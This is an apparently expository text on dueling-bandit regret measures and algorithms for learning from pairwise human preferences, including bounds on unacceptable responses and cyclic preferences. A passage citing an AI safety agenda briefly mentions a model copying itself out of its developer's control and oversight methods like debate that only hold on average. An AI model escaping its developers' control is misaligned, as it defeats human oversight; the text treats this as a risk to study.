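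Weak regret depends only on the better of the two responses, so a round adds more than $m$ only if both are unacceptable. If weak regret is at most 200, both responses are therefore unacceptable in fewer than 400 of the 10,000 rounds. But even a weak regret of zero allows one unacceptable response in every round.

An average regret of 200 corresponds to a total shortfall of 400 across the 20,000 displayed responses, so fewer than 800 of them (again 4%) are unacceptable. But if each appears beside an acceptable one, up to 799 rounds, or about 8%, contain an unacceptable response. By Ailon and colleagues' result, the expected number of rounds in which the user chooses an unacceptable response is still below 400.

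The margin and the regret must be in the same units. A response exactly at the threshold scores 0.5 below the best one, so under the Bradley-Terry model the best one beats it with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.6225, which is 0.1225 above an even chance. If the regret of 200 is in win-probability units, the bound becomes $200/0.1225$, or about 1,633 rounds.

The bound is looser because a regret of 200 is much worse when measured in win probability than in utility. A utility gap is at least four times the matching win-probability gap, so a learner with a strong regret of 200 in utility has at most 50 in win probability, which gives a bound of about 408 rounds. Win-probability gaps also cannot exceed 0.5, so with a regret of 200 in win probability, the bound never drops below 400 rounds, however large the margin is.

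The all-or-nothing definition needs no margin. As long as the best option is acceptable, every round with an unacceptable response adds one unit of regret, so a strong regret of 200 allows at most 200 such rounds. However, the second-best response adds as much regret as the worst. The definition may suit a company choosing among a handful of ranking methods, but a language model can write thousands of nearly equivalent answers, and all but one would count as failures.

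The table gives the resulting bounds for a reported regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds, with a utility margin of 0.5 and win probabilities calculated from utilities using the Bradley-Terry model.

| Source | Regret of a pair | Unit | Limit on rounds with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Frazier; Wang and Ding | 1 unless both are the best | Rounds | 200 |
| Ailon and colleagues; Verma and colleagues | Mean | Utility gap | 800 |
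| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (strong) | Maximum | Win-probability gap | 1,633 |
| Yue and colleagues (strong) | Sum | Win-probability gap | 1,633 |
| Saha and Krishnamurthy | Mean | Twice the win-probability gap | 1,633 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (average) | Mean | Win-probability gap | 3,266 |

The same number can thus mean that 2% of rounds contain a bad response or that nearly a third do.

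### What the count assumes

Low strong regret guarantees two acceptable responses only if the best available response is acceptable. In the earlier example, the two scripts for prompt B are worth −1 and −2. A learner achieves zero strong regret by showing the script worth −1 twice, because it is the better of the two, but that script doesn't work.

The margin varies from prompt to prompt. The count still holds for prompts whose margin is at least $m$, but we have to treat the rest as possible failures. Suppose that 9,500 of the 10,000 prompts have a margin of at least 0.5, another 300 have a smaller positive margin, and 200 have no acceptable response. With a strong regret of 200, fewer than 400 prompts in the first group show an unacceptable response, so fewer than 900 prompts do in total. The 200 prompts with no acceptable response fail whatever the learner does. A smaller $m$ would move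 some of the 300 prompts into the first group, but it would also raise the bound $R/m$.

A developer also has to know the margin and cannot get it from comparisons alone. Interpreting the 4% requires checking at least some responses against an absolute standard.

The bound can also be pessimistic. If the margin $m$ is 0.5 and every displayed response is 0.1 units below the best, no round is bad. But strong regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, so the formula allows almost 2,000 bad rounds. Once regret reaches $mT$, which is 5,000 here, the formula no longer gives a useful limit. Sublinear regret makes the bound more useful. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, from 200 after 10,000 rounds to 2,000 after a million, the limit rises from 400 bad rounds to 4,000, but falls from 4% of all rounds to 0.4%.

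The argument above also depends on comparing each round with the best response for that round's prompt. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* lets the quality of each option change from round to round, and compares the learner with the single option that does best over the whole period. The learner can beat that option in some rounds, and the surplus cancels earlier losses, so a low total regret no longer limits the number of bad rounds.

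Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish guarantees on expected regret from guarantees that hold with high probability. If expected strong regret is at most 200, the expected number of bad rounds is below 400, but a single run may have more. The chance of 4,000 or more bad rounds is below 10%, since otherwise those runs alone would bring the average to 400. If regret stays below 200 with 95% probability, those runs have fewer than 400 bad rounds, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other 5%.

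The count also doesn't identify which rounds fail. They may all come early, while the learner is still exploring, or involve one kind of question. If 300 of the 10,000 prompts are about medicine doses, the learner could show an unacceptable response for every one and stay within the limit.

### Simple regret

When paid annotators supply the comparisons, what matters most is usually the released model, and simple regret measures only that. If learning ends with a recommended policy $\hat\pi$, its simple regret is the expected shortfall of its response to a new prompt:

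$$S(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y^*(x))-r(x,y)\big],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the best response to $x$. Wang and Ding separate this from the regrets above, which cover the whole interaction. A learner could show annotators 10,000 pairs of terrible responses, learn from them which response is best and finish with a simple regret of zero.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a related guarantee called "probably approximately correct". The learner stops after a limited number of comparisons and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the margin, measured in the same units, the returned option is acceptable with at least that probability. For a utility margin of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.12 in win probability is small enough. Every comparison counts equally in this setting,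 whatever the quality of the two options, so the guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the options shown to raters.

The reverse direction is more useful, because low cumulative regret can produce a policy with low simple regret. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy that generates the pair for round $t$ and then returns one of the two responses at random. After $T$ rounds, pick one round $\tau$ at random, with equal chances, and recommend $\pi_\tau$. If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, then

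$$\mathbb{E}[S(\pi_\tau)]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[S(\pi_t)]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_t(a_t)+d_t(b_t)}{2}\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{avg}}]}{T}.$$

The first equality holds because every round is equally likely. The second holds because $\pi_t$ depends only on earlier rounds, so $x_t$ is as new to it as any prompt after release. An average regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds gives an expected simple regret of 0.02. If the margin is 0.5 on every prompt, the probability that the recommended policy gives an unacceptable response to a new prompt is below $0.02/0.5 = 4\%$, the same as before.

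A released system that will keep showing pairs can reuse the whole procedure from round $\tau$. The expected shortfall of the worse response is then strong regret divided by $T$, so a strong regret of 200 means that fewer than 4% of new pairs contain an unacceptable response. Weak regret gives no such guarantee, because a learner that always shows the best and the worst response in random order has zero weak regret, but picking one of the two at random returns the worst response half the time.

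The reason for picking a random round is that a limit on total regret allows the last round to be a bad one, even though its policy has learned the most. Drawing only from the final 5,000 rounds is a compromise that is probably better in practice but weakens the guarantee. In the worst case all 200 units of regret fall in those rounds, so the expected simple regret is at most 0.04 and the failure probability is below 8%.

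The 4% is also an average over the draw, so it would allow almost a 4% chance of releasing a policy that fails on every prompt.

### Whether an average guarantee is enough

Low regret so far leaves room under a regret bound for later failures. Suppose strong regret is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds and stands at 50 after the first 5,000. The remaining 150 would allow 299 bad rounds in a row, starting with the next one. The bound alone therefore gives no assurance about the next response. This problem is worse if the kinds of prompts change after release, because the system may then need human feedback faster than people can give it.

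Average guarantees can be defended on the grounds that they still limit how long the learner can keep failing. With 150 units of regret left and a margin of 0.5, it can't fail 300 times in a row, so someone who repeats a task 300 times will get at least one pair in which both responses are acceptable. Three hundred repetitions may be a tiny part of a training run. If the prompts change, the learner may need new data, but so may any machine-learning system when its task changes. This defence seems right for training and for products such as web search, in which many small gains and losses add up, but it doesn't much help a person who asks once and acts on the answer.

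In the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory* notes that online training, in which a system keeps learning on the inputs it currently meets, reduces the mismatch between training and use but gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors remain possible. The agenda covers settings where one error could cause large-scale harm, including medicine, where a mistake could be a typo in a discharge note or a recommendation of 100 times the right dose, and automated AI research, where one error might let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

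Some oversight methods have the same limitation. AISI mentions prover-estimator debate, which trains AI systems through structured argument and guarantees that a property such as honesty holds in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. At $\varepsilon=4\%$, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent uses is 98%.

Total strong regret would have to be no more than $m$ to rule out every unacceptable response. With a margin of 0.5, that means a total of at most 0.5 over all 10,000 rounds. A learner that starts without knowing which responses are good would probably exceed this within its first few rounds, unless nearly every response it could show was acceptable. Better learning algorithms can reduce the share of failures, but a guarantee of no failures has to come from something other than the learning algorithm.

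How bad the failures can be also depends on the units of regret. If strong regret in utility is at most 200, fewer than 20 rounds can include a response more than 10 units below the best, and no round can include one more than 200 units below. In win probability, the typo and the overdose each add at most 0.5 to regret. The same bound of 200 therefore allows about 400 rounds with a response more than 10 utility units below the best, which is nearly the same as the limit for any response that clearly loses, and it doesn't limit how far below the best a response can be.

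An attacker can make a rare failure common by searching for the prompts that cause it. A guarantee that assumes randomly drawn prompts then no longer applies, and the 4% can become 100% for the prompts the attacker sends. AISI argues that average-case safety arguments give little assurance against such an attacker. It asks whether systems could be limited in what they do in the remaining $\varepsilon$ of cases, and whether methods like online training could be applied to candidate actions before the system takes one. For a chatbot, that would mean checking both responses before the user sees either, and recognising an unacceptable response even when the alternative is worse.

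## How algorithms come to show two good options, and at what cost

Suppose a company can choose among $K$ ranking methods, and one of them wins more than half of its duels against each of the others. This method is called a Condorcet winner in the dueling-bandit literature. Suppose also that the win probabilities stay fixed and that the learner initially knows only which methods are available. The gap of method $k$, written $\Delta_k$, is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus 0.5.

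Showing the best option twice gives the best possible pair, but Ailon and colleagues point out that the result of such a duel is a coin flip, so the learner gets no information from it. Every informative duel includes at least one option that isn't the best. An algorithm therefore has to decide how long to keep testing an option that looks worse.

### Interleaved Filter

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* describes Interleaved Filter, which Yue and colleagues designed as a knockout tournament. The learner picks a random option as its candidate and shows it in the first slot, while the other options take turns in the second. For each challenger, the learner estimates how often the candidate wins, with a confidence interval. When an interval no longer includes 0.5, the learner permanently eliminates whichever of the two options is behind. If that is the candidate,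 the challenger replaces it and the learner resets its estimates. When no challengers remain, the learner shows the surviving candidate in both slots until the end.

The option in the first slot improves because the algorithm replaces it only with one that beats it. The second slot improves more slowly because the algorithm keeps showing each remaining option there until it rules that option out.

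The intervals have an error probability of $1/(TK^2)$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The probability has to be this small because elimination is final, so a learner that eliminated the best option early would show a worse one for the rest of the run. Because the probability depends on $T$, the developer has to fix $T$ in advance.

Yue and colleagues proved that if the options have a consistent order from best to worst, strong regret is $O\big(\tfrac{K\log K}{\varepsilon}\log T\big)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap of the second-best option and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. A second version of the algorithm removes the $\log K$. Whenever a challenger replaces the candidate, the algorithm also drops every option that the old candidate was beating on the current estimates, without waiting for the confidence intervals to rule those options out. If the challenger beats the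 old candidate and the old candidate beats those options, a consistent order implies that the challenger beats them too.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, eliminate nothing permanently. Their algorithm, RUCB, applies the optimism of ordinary bandits to every pair. If option $i$ has met option $j$ in $n_{ij}$ duels and won a share $\hat p_{ij}$ of them, the optimistic estimate of its win probability in round $t$ is

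$$U_{ij}=\hat p_{ij}+\sqrt{\alpha\log(t)/n_{ij}},\qquad U_{ii}=\tfrac12,$$

with $\alpha$ a constant above 0.5. The learner draws the first option from those that might still be the best, meaning that their optimistic estimate is at least 0.5 against every rival. The second option is the one with the highest optimistic chance of beating the first.

The learner sets $U_{ii}=\tfrac12$, so an option's estimate against itself is fixed at 0.5. Once every other option's estimate against the first option has fallen below 0.5, the first option is the strongest opponent left, and the learner shows it in both slots.

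Suppose a rival wins 40% of its duels against the best option, and $\alpha$ is 0.51. In round 10,000, the rival's optimistic estimate is 0.62 if the two have met 100 times and 0.47 if they have met 1,000 times. It falls below 0.5 at about 470 duels. Between duels, the estimate rises as $\log t$ grows, so the algorithm eventually tests the rival again. By round 1,000,000, it takes about 705 duels to keep the estimate below 0.5.

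RUCB requires only that a Condorcet winner exists, and the other options can beat one another in any pattern. Its strong regret is $O(K\log t)$ at every round $t$, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance how long the system will run.

### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of an optimistic bonus. The learner represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution, draws a value from it, and acts as if that value were true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) uses this method to choose both options in each comparison, and *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) gives the procedure line by line.

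If $i$ has beaten $j$ in $B_{ij}$ duels, the learner models the chance that $i$ beats $j$ with a Beta distribution with parameters $B_{ij}+1$ and $B_{ji}+1$. For the first slot, the learner uses confidence bounds like RUCB's to count how many rivals each option might still beat, and keeps the options with the highest count. It then draws a win probability for every pair and picks the kept option that beats the most rivals in that draw. For the second slot, it makes new draws of each other option's chance of beating the first, gives the first option a value of 0.5 against itself, and picks the option with the highest value.

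If a rival has won 40 of 100 duels against the best option, the value drawn for it has about a 2% chance of exceeding 0.5. If it has won 400 of 1,000, the chance is below one in a billion. As the records grow, the best option therefore fills the second slot more and more often.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the regret as $O(K\log T+K^2\log\log T)$ when there is a Condorcet winner and no pair is evenly matched. For $K=50$ options and $T=1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, $K\log T$ is about 690 and $K^2\log\log T$ about 6,560, so the second term is larger unless the hidden constants differ a lot, even though $\log\log T$ hardly grows with $T$.

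### Sparring

Ordinary bandit algorithms were well understood by 2014, and Ailon and colleagues looked for ways to reuse them. In their Sparring method, one bandit algorithm chooses the left option and another chooses the right one. After the duel, the algorithm whose option won receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. Neither algorithm has to be designed to account for the other.

A short calculation shows why this should produce good pairs. Say the left algorithm shows $a$ and the right one shows $b$. If the left algorithm had played the best option instead, it would have won with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta_b$, and the right one would have won with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta_a$. Their actual chances of winning add up to 1. Together they therefore fall short by

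$$\big(\tfrac12+\Delta_b\big)+\big(\tfrac12+\Delta_a\big)-1=\Delta_a+\Delta_b,$$

which is twice the average regret of the pair. If both algorithms have low regret in their own games, both slots have to be good.

Standard guarantees for bandits assume fixed reward distributions, but the left algorithm's chance of winning depends on what the right algorithm is showing, which changes as the right algorithm learns. Ailon and colleagues could only conjecture a regret bound, and they worried that the two algorithms might get each other stuck on a poor pair. But they also expected a helpful feedback loop, in which one algorithm's rewards become more stable as the other plays the best option more often.

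"Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits" reports experiments with six options in which Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 scenarios, averaged over 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds. The paper proves regret bounds for two other designs, assuming that win probability is a linear function of the utility difference. One of them, MultiSBM, runs a separate bandit algorithm for each option. In each round, the option from the previous round's right slot moves to the left slot, and that option's algorithm picks its opponent. MultiSBM's regret over $T$ rounds grows with $\log T$ at the same rate as the regret of a single ordinary bandit algorithm.

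A proof for a Sparring-style method came eight years later. *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues) reports that Saha and Gaillard (2022) used the bandit algorithm Tsallis-INF, which has guarantees for both fixed rewards and rewards that an opponent manipulates. When each side runs Tsallis-INF, strong regret is of order $\sum_k \log(T)/\Delta_k$, summed over all options except the best.

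### Why strong regret has to keep growing

All four designs have regret that grows with the logarithm of time, and a better algorithm can't avoid this. Suppose an option has lost 60% of its duels against the leader, and the learner is thinking of dropping it. An option that is really just as good as the leader could have the same record through bad luck. After $n$ duels, the chance of that is roughly $e^{-nd}$, where $d$ measures how far a 40% win rate is from an even match:

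$$d(p,\tfrac12)=p\log(2p)+(1-p)\log\big(2(1-p)\big),\qquad d(0.4,\tfrac12)\approx 0.0201.$$

If the learner stops after 100 duels, it has a 13% chance of settling on the wrong option. Over 10,000 rounds, it would lose more than 1,300 rounds on average to that mistake. After about 457 duels, the chance falls to one in 10,000 and the expected loss to about one round. A learner that will run for longer has more to lose from the same mistake, so it needs more duels, about $\log(T)/d$, and each one shows a user the doubtful option.

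Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. It covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ whatever the preferences are, which excludes a learner that simply guesses the right option from the start. For such algorithms,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{avg}}]}{\log T}\;\ge\;\sum_{k}\;\min_{i\in O_k}\frac{\Delta_k+\Delta_i}{2\,d(p_{k,i},\tfrac12)}.$$

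The sum runs over all options except the best, $O_k$ is the set of options that beat $k$, and $p_{k,i}$ is the probability that $k$ beats $i$. Each term is the number of duels needed to rule out $k$, per unit of $\log T$, multiplied by the average regret of showing $k$ with $i$. Saad and colleagues use the squared gap $(p_{k,i}-\tfrac12)^2$ in place of $d$, which changes the bound only by a constant factor when the gap is small. Strong regret is never lower than average regret, so it must grow too. Komiyama and colleagues also gave the first algorithm whose regret bound matches this limit.

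The minimum in the formula means that an algorithm may show fewer inferior options overall if it rules out an option through duels that don't involve the best option. Suppose option $k$ wins 40% of its duels against the best option but only 10% against a third option, which also has a gap of 0.1. Ruling out $k$ over 10,000 rounds takes about 457 duels against the best option or about 25 against the third. Each duel against the third option shows a user two inferior options instead of one, but the total is only about 50, compared with about 457.

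The limit also shows how often users must see each inferior option. The table gives $\log(T)/d$ for options that the learner tests against the best one.

| Chance that the best option beats it | Showings in 10,000 rounds | Showings in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,840 | 2,760 |
| 0.60 | 460 | 690 |
| 0.80 | 48 | 72 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 28 |

The options that users see most often are nearly as good as the best, which is fairly good for the quality of both slots. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 0.95 for the best option corresponds to a utility difference of about 3, and an option that bad needs only 19 showings in 10,000 rounds. But testing 1,000 such options would take 19,000 rounds, so a system that runs for 10,000 would never finish testing them.

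### Why weak regret can stop growing

Weak regret depends only on the better of the two options shown. If the best option overall is in one slot, the round adds no weak regret, whatever is in the other, so the learner can go on testing doubtful options there forever. The total stays bounded if rounds without the best option become rare fast enough.

Chen and Frazier achieve this with an algorithm called Winner Stays. Each option's score is its wins minus its losses. The learner always shows the two options with the highest scores and breaks ties in favour of options from the previous duel. Here is a possible run with three options, of which A is the best, showing the scores after each duel.

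| Duel | Pair | Winner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | B, A | A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | A, B | B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | B, A | A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | A, B | A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | A, B | A | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 7 | A, C | A | 4 | −2 | −2 |

The first pair is chosen at random, and here it is B and C. B wins and stays, and A replaces C because A's score of 0 is higher than C's. A and B then trade wins until A reaches a score of 2 in duel 5. That completes the first pass through the list, with A at 2 and the others at −1. In the second pass, A beats each rival immediately.

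A becomes harder to dislodge as its lead grows. To take over in the match at duel 6, B would have to get four wins ahead of A before A got one ahead. If A wins 80% of its duels, the chance of this is about 0.3%. At the start of the third pass, a rival would have to get seven wins ahead. Because the chance of an upset shrinks exponentially from pass to pass, the expected number of duels without A stays finite even if the system runs forever.

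In this run, only the first duel leaves out A, so weak regret is 1 under the all-or-nothing definition. Strong regret is 7 because the algorithm never pairs an option with itself.

Chen and Frazier prove that with $N$ options and a Condorcet winner, expected weak regret is at most

$$\frac{N}{(2p-1)^2}+\frac{pN^2}{(2p-1)^3},$$

where $p$ is the smallest win probability above 0.5 among all pairs. There is no $T$ in this formula. For three options with $p=0.8$ it gives about 42 rounds. With $p=0.55$ it gives 5,250, so "constant" doesn't necessarily mean small. The value of $p$ also covers pairs of bad options, so two bad options that are almost evenly matched are enough to make the guarantee nearly worthless. If the options have a consistent order, a second theorem replaces $N^2$ by $N\log N$, though with a higher power of $2p-1$.

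### Simulations of weak and strong regret

Chen and Frazier tested Winner Stays on 50 options with a consistent order, in which the better option of any pair won with probability 0.8. It found the best option after about 500 comparisons, and its weak regret then levelled off. RUCB's regret was still rising almost linearly over the same horizon. Chen and Frazier's theorem for ordered options allows more than 5,500 rounds of regret in this setting, so Winner Stays did much better than its guarantee.

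Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, so Winner Stays finished before it could have tried half of them. RUCB has to try many more because it assumes either option in an untried pair might win. Chen and Frazier note that with 50 options, many dueling-bandit algorithms need around 10,000 comparisons before their regret becomes logarithmic. Judging RUCB this early is therefore a little unfair, since its designers built it for strong regret and long runs, but a company with 500 users would care about early performance.

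A second test used 100 Las Vegas restaurants from Yelp. Chen and Frazier estimated 49 reviewers' tastes from their reviews and simulated their choices. Winner Stays again found the best restaurant after about 500 comparisons.

After the best option has settled in the first slot, Winner Stays keeps cycling through all the others in the second slot. In the 50-option simulation, each of the other 49 would appear in about one duel in 49. If ten of them are unacceptable, roughly 20% of users see an unacceptable option, and this share never falls. Over a million rounds, that is about 204,000 showings, compared with about 720 for a learner at the logarithmic limit.

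Chen and Frazier's variant for strong regret alternates between running a pass of Winner Stays and showing that pass's winner in both slots while ignoring the feedback. The commitment period after pass $\ell$ lasts about $\beta^\ell$ rounds, with $\beta$ slightly above 1. The chance that the pass produced the wrong winner is below $\big(\tfrac{1-p}{p}\big)^\ell$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\tfrac{p}{1-p}$, the commitment periods grow more slowly than the risk of error shrinks, so each adds at most one round of regret on average. The number of passes grows with $\log T$, and strong regret is $O(N^2+N\log T)$.

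They compared this variant with seven other algorithms, including RUCB and the one from Komiyama and colleagues, on two datasets. One recorded the preferences of 5,000 people among 16 kinds of sushi, and the other compared five search-ranking methods. The variant had the lowest strong regret on both, whether regret was all-or-nothing or measured in utilities. One weakness, which the plots don't show, is that the right $\beta$ depends on $p$, which the developer doesn't know. The value used in the experiments, 1.1, satisfies the theorem only if $p$ is above about 0.524. RUCB and Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm also have bounds that worsen less when some options are nearly equal.

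### Weak regret with many options

The $N^2$ in the bound for Winner Stays makes the bound large when there are many options. Saad and colleagues reduce this term with an algorithm called WR-TINF, which requires only a Condorcet winner and no knowledge of the gaps. The algorithm keeps a probability for each option and updates these probabilities after every duel. Before each duel, it makes two trial draws from them without showing the result. If the draws differ, the probabilities are still spread out, and the algorithm draws both displayed options from them. If the draws agree, the probabilities are probably concentrated on one option. The algorithm then draws the first displayed option from them and the second from a flatter distribution, in which each probability is raised to the power 2/3 and rescaled.

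With probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, for example, the flatter distribution gives about 91%, 4% and 4%. The second slot therefore tests an outsider about four times as often as the first. With $\Delta_*$ as the smallest gap between the best option and any other, the weak regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\Delta_*}}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{1}{\Delta_k}}\;\le\;\frac{K}{\Delta_*}.$$

Doubling the number of options doubles the right-hand side but quadruples the main term for Winner Stays. Near-ties between two bad options no longer matter, because the formula contains only each option's gap to the best one.

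Saad and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, the first for weak regret. When the best option has the same gap to every other option and no two of the others differ by more than that, no algorithm can do better than order $K/\Delta_*$. When the other options differ much more from one another than from the best, WR-TINF is not the right choice. Suppose there are 100 options, the best has a gap of only 0.02 to each of the others, and each of those loses to some rival by a gap of 0.4. Comparing an option with that rival rules it out faster than comparing it with the best. A second algorithm, WR-EXP3-IX, searches for these rivals, and its bound is of order $K^2\Delta_*/0.4^2=1{,}250$, compared with $K/\Delta_*=5{,}000$ for WR-TINF. Both figures leave out constants, and the first also leaves out logarithmic factors.

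The simulations by Saad and colleagues are consistent with this. WR-TINF had higher weak regret than Winner Stays with 30 ordered options, but lower weak regret with 400 options that had a clear winner and no consistent order among the rest. Winner Stays did badly in some of those runs because the best option lost an early comparison and wasn't tried again until after hundreds of others.

The experiment with 150 options also measured strong regret. Strong regret grew linearly for Winner Stays and WR-EXP3-IX, which never show the same option in both slots at once. WR-TINF did well on this measure, although its design and theorem concern weak regret. This may be its most attractive feature for a developer who cares about both slots, but the evidence comes from only 20 runs in one simulated setting.

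### When preferences change

The bounds so far assume fixed win probabilities. When preferences change, the algorithm can take a long time to show the new best option if the old one has a large lead. In the three-option example, A is at 200 after 100 passes and the others are at −100. If users now like B best and A least, and the next challenger is C, then C must beat A 301 more times than it loses before B gets a turn. At a win probability of 0.8, that takes about 500 duels, none of which include B. If preferences changed after 1,000 passes instead, it would take about 5,000.

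*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) studies preferences that change abruptly at unknown times, as when a different person starts using a shared account. Its algorithm, Beat the Winner Reset, also keeps a winner in one slot, but the winner plays a new match against each challenger, and the first to reach a set number of wins stays. This target rises with each match the winner survives and returns to its starting value when a challenger wins. If the smallest gap is 0.1, the target is 67 wins in the first match and 168 in the tenth. The winner's earlier victories therefore protect it only a little. However, the developer has to know the smallest gap to set the targets.

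With fixed preferences, expected weak regret under this algorithm is at most $20K\log K/\Delta_*^2$. This bound grows more slowly with $K$ than the one for Winner Stays, but its constant is large. For the 50-option simulation, the bound is about 43,000 rounds, while Chen and Frazier's theorem for a Condorcet winner gives about 9,400. If the preferences change $M-1$ times, the bound becomes $21KM\log(K+T)/\Delta_*^2$, where $\Delta_*$ is now the smallest gap in any period. Weak regret is no longer constant in $T$, because a longer winning streak raises the target and delays the switch.

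The other remedy is to watch for changes and start again when one is detected. Kolpaczki and colleagues' algorithm DETECT first runs an ordinary dueling-bandit algorithm until it names a likely winner. It then shows this option beside each of the others in turn, and restarts if the recent results of any pair differ too much from the earlier ones. These tests add no weak regret as long as the named winner is right, but they do add strong regret. The version for strong regret sets aside a share of rounds to test all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in rotation, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and it needs $T$ and $M$ in advance.

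*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* places no restriction on how preferences change. An opponent may set new utilities between 0 and 1 in each round, and the probability that one option beats another is a linear function of the difference in their utilities. The first option is chosen by Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm for such opponents, which favours options with low estimated losses. The second is picked at random from the rest, so that all first options face the same mix of rivals. The thesis proves that expected weak regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ options is at most $\sqrt{3(K-1)T\log K}$, measured against the best single option over the whole period. For 50 options, this bound is 0.24 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.024 after a million. The proof bounds only the first option's regret and does not show that the second option is better than a random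 choice.

No algorithm can guarantee regret of much lower order than $\sqrt{T}$, either. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there are preferences with $M$ periods for which all-or-nothing weak regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KMT}$. With a single period this is still $\sqrt{KT}$. This doesn't contradict the constant bounds, because those hold for fixed gaps as $T$ grows, while the lower bound uses gaps that can be made tiny depending on $T$.

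In the examples with fixed preferences, the share of bad rounds fell as the system ran longer. If preferences instead keep changing at a steady rate, say once every 10,000 rounds, then $M$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the lower bound. For ten options, the bound is about 3% of rounds, up to a constant factor, however long the system runs.

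## What can be guaranteed when preferences are cyclic

Regret measures the distance from a best option, and some preferences don't have one. Suppose three users each rank the same three Kubernetes scripts.

| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each user is consistent, but the group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No utility function $r$ fits the group's preferences, because it would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$.

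A single rater can produce the same cycle. If the rows stand for readability, speed and error handling, a rater who picks whichever script is better on two of the three criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

If each user ranks responses consistently, there is a limit to how strong a short cycle can be. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2 and cannot all exceed two-thirds. Longer cycles can be stronger. If ten users rank ten scripts in the same circular order but each starts at a different script, every script loses to the one before it in that order 90% of the time.

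*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that with three or more raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The proof uses the Luce model, in which raters rank responses by repeatedly picking one with probability proportional to its utility.

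This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the cycles come from chance disagreements in a small panel. The Luce model's underlying win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model and contain no cycles. There can also still be a Condorcet winner when the cycle is only among mediocre responses. But Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues report in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice, and they consider its existence especially doubtful when the learner chooses from a large set of policies.

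Without a Condorcet winner, the earlier definitions of regret no longer work. If a developer treats A as the best script, C's shortfall is the probability that A beats C minus 0.5, which is $-1/6$ in the example. A learner could then get negative regret by always showing C, even though B beats C.

### Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners

A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options, and a Borda winner has the highest probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Both always exist, although several options may tie.

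If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, all three tie under both the Copeland and Borda rules. Adding an exact copy of B makes A the winner under both. A then beats two of its three opponents and wins 63% of its duels on average, compared with 50% for each copy of B and 37% for C. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, since a large set of policies may contain many identical ones. A language model can similarly write nearly the same answer many times.

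Reward models have this flaw too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use an earlier finding that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the options by their Borda scores. With cyclic preferences, the top-scoring response can therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, liken reward-model training to finding a Copeland winner, but their formula adds up how far each option is ahead of every other, which gives the Borda winner. The two rules agree when one option in every pair always wins, but they can differ otherwise.

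Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner, which can be a random mixture of options. Let $C(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that $b$ beats $a$. This lead is 0.8 if $a$ wins 90% of the time and 0 if the two are evenly matched. A mixture $w$ is a von Neumann winner if

$$\sum_a w(a)\,C(a,b)\ge 0\quad\text{for every option } b.$$

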